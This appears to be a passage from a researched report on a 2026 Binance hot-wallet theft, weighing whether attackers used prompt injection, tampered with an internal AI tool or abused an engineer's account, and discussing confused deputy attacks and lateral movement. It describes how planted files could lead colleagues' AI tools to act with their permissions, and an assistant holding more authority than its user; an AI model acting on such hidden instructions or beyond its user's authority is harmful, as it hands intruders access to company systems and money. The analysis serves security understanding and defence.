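The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so the simplest explanation is that they used the tool through that engineer's account. Constantin's description of them using the computer "together with" the tool fits this explanation best. However, Anadolu Ajansı lists the takeover of internal AI tools among the attackers' techniques, and Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool to Steal* (2026) calls the tools "compromised". Those words could mean that the attackers altered the tool itself, or they could loosely describe misuse through a stolen account.

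Prompt injection has the least support, because none of these accounts mentions hidden instructions. It is still possible, because an intruder with access to an engineer's computer may be able to change files that colleagues' AI tools later read, and those tools would then act with the colleagues' permissions.

If the attackers used prompt injection, the Binance theft would be by far the most expensive known case of it, and strong evidence that hidden instructions can defeat a large company's defences. If they instead typed requests through an engineer's account, the theft would provide almost no evidence about how easily a model can be fooled, because the model would have received the requests as though they came from the user, as in the Nx attack.

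The theft counts as an attack on deployed AI in either case, because the attackers used Binance's own system against the company. The tool seems to have done what they wanted, but its model may not have had to follow any malicious instructions if they had altered the software around it.

The tool's permissions may have mattered more than its model. An engineer should not normally be able to take control of two colleagues' systems. If the tool could do so on his behalf, it had more authority than he did, and anyone who took over his account gained that extra authority. This would be a confused deputy attack, as in the Grok case, but without a coded message. If the tool only answered questions, the failure may have been in what it was allowed to reveal.

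Binance's logs could probably settle the matter. They should show which account sent requests to the tool on 20 October, what those requests were, what material the tool had read and what it did in response.

### A new method or ordinary credential abuse

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a cybersecurity expert's view that Binance's AI tools became part of the attack and that the attack exposed failures in workplace AI security. This could mean the attackers found a new method or abused an employee's access in a familiar way.

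The other steps in the attack, as Binance described it, did not need AI. People can tamper with a developer tool, invent an employer or run a script with stolen credentials without it. The attackers may still have used AI to prepare the interviews or write their malware.

Fourteen months earlier, the Nx malware had also given orders to AI tools on developers' own computers, but those tools only searched the machine they were running on. At Binance, the tool reportedly helped the attackers move between employees' systems, a technique known as lateral movement. This is more serious because it can turn one careless download into access to the systems that control a company's money.

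The same facts can also be read as ordinary credential abuse. Intruders who take over an employee's computer commonly use whatever that employee can use, including shared folders, chat and remote-support software. On this view, the AI tool was one more internal service with too much access, and it would have posed little risk if the company had properly restricted the engineer's account.

The attackers might also have succeeded without the tool. They had already broken into two engineers' computers by other means and could have tried the same methods on the wallet developers. That would have taken time, since the September approach needed several rounds of interviews, and each new attempt would have given Binance another chance to notice. So the tool may have saved them weeks of work without being necessary for the theft.

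On the available evidence, credential abuse contributed more to the theft than any weakness specific to AI. The attackers gained access through malware and took the funds through a signing service that accepted stolen credentials. Limits on what that service would sign could have reduced the loss regardless of how the attackers used the AI tool. Binance is now reviewing its signing policy and hot-wallet controls.

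The tool's role in the theft is still a warning to other companies that an assistant able to search or change many internal systems can help intruders as well as employees. Binance may have increased this risk by adopting AI quickly. Its co-chief executive Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. The article does not connect those permissions to the tool used in the theft, so her remark supports the permissions explanation but does not confirm it.

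### The attribution to North Korea

The FBI blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a hacking group it links to North Korea. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, made the same connection with "high confidence", according to EconoTimes' *Binance Pledges to Cover $6.3 Billion Loss After Hot-Wallet Hack*. Binance had not confirmed the connection as of 31 October, but its incident report three days later cited the FBI's finding that North Korea was responsible. North Korea denies responsibility.

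Even conclusive proof of the FBI's attribution to a North Korean group would not make Binance's account of the AI tool more certain. Such a group, like any other attacker, could have deceived the model or simply used a stolen account.

### How far to trust Binance's account

The theft itself is beyond reasonable doubt, because the transfers are on public ledgers. TRM Labs estimated them at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, very close to Binance's figure. The tool's role is much harder to check, because the evidence for it is Binance's preliminary account, which news organisations repeated but could not test against the company's internal records.

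Binance's description of a sophisticated campaign in several stages makes its defences look less careless. But the company gains little by admitting that intruders used its AI tool, particularly while it is still promoting AI internally, so that admission is fairly credible. It does not show how much the tool contributed.

Binance reported about $3 billion frozen on 30 October and $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Makhana Mornings notes that the later figure depends on market prices and further checks, and that frozen assets are not the same as returned money. Slashdot reports that co-chief executive Richard Teng said Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets. That is not necessarily the share recovered from the thieves, because Binance had promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund for users and its own money. On 26 November, four weeks after the theft,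 Binance announced that it had restored withdrawals.

Binance promised that outsiders would review its findings. On 24 November, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that Binance had engaged three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. Four days later, EconoTimes still said only that Binance had invited three companies to do the audits. Neither article reports any results.

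Those audits may not answer the main question about the AI tool, which is how the attackers used it. Bulusu describes them as reviews of Binance's security procedures, so auditors could check its present defences, and approve the rebuilt tool and its new access controls, without reconstructing or disclosing what happened on 20 October.
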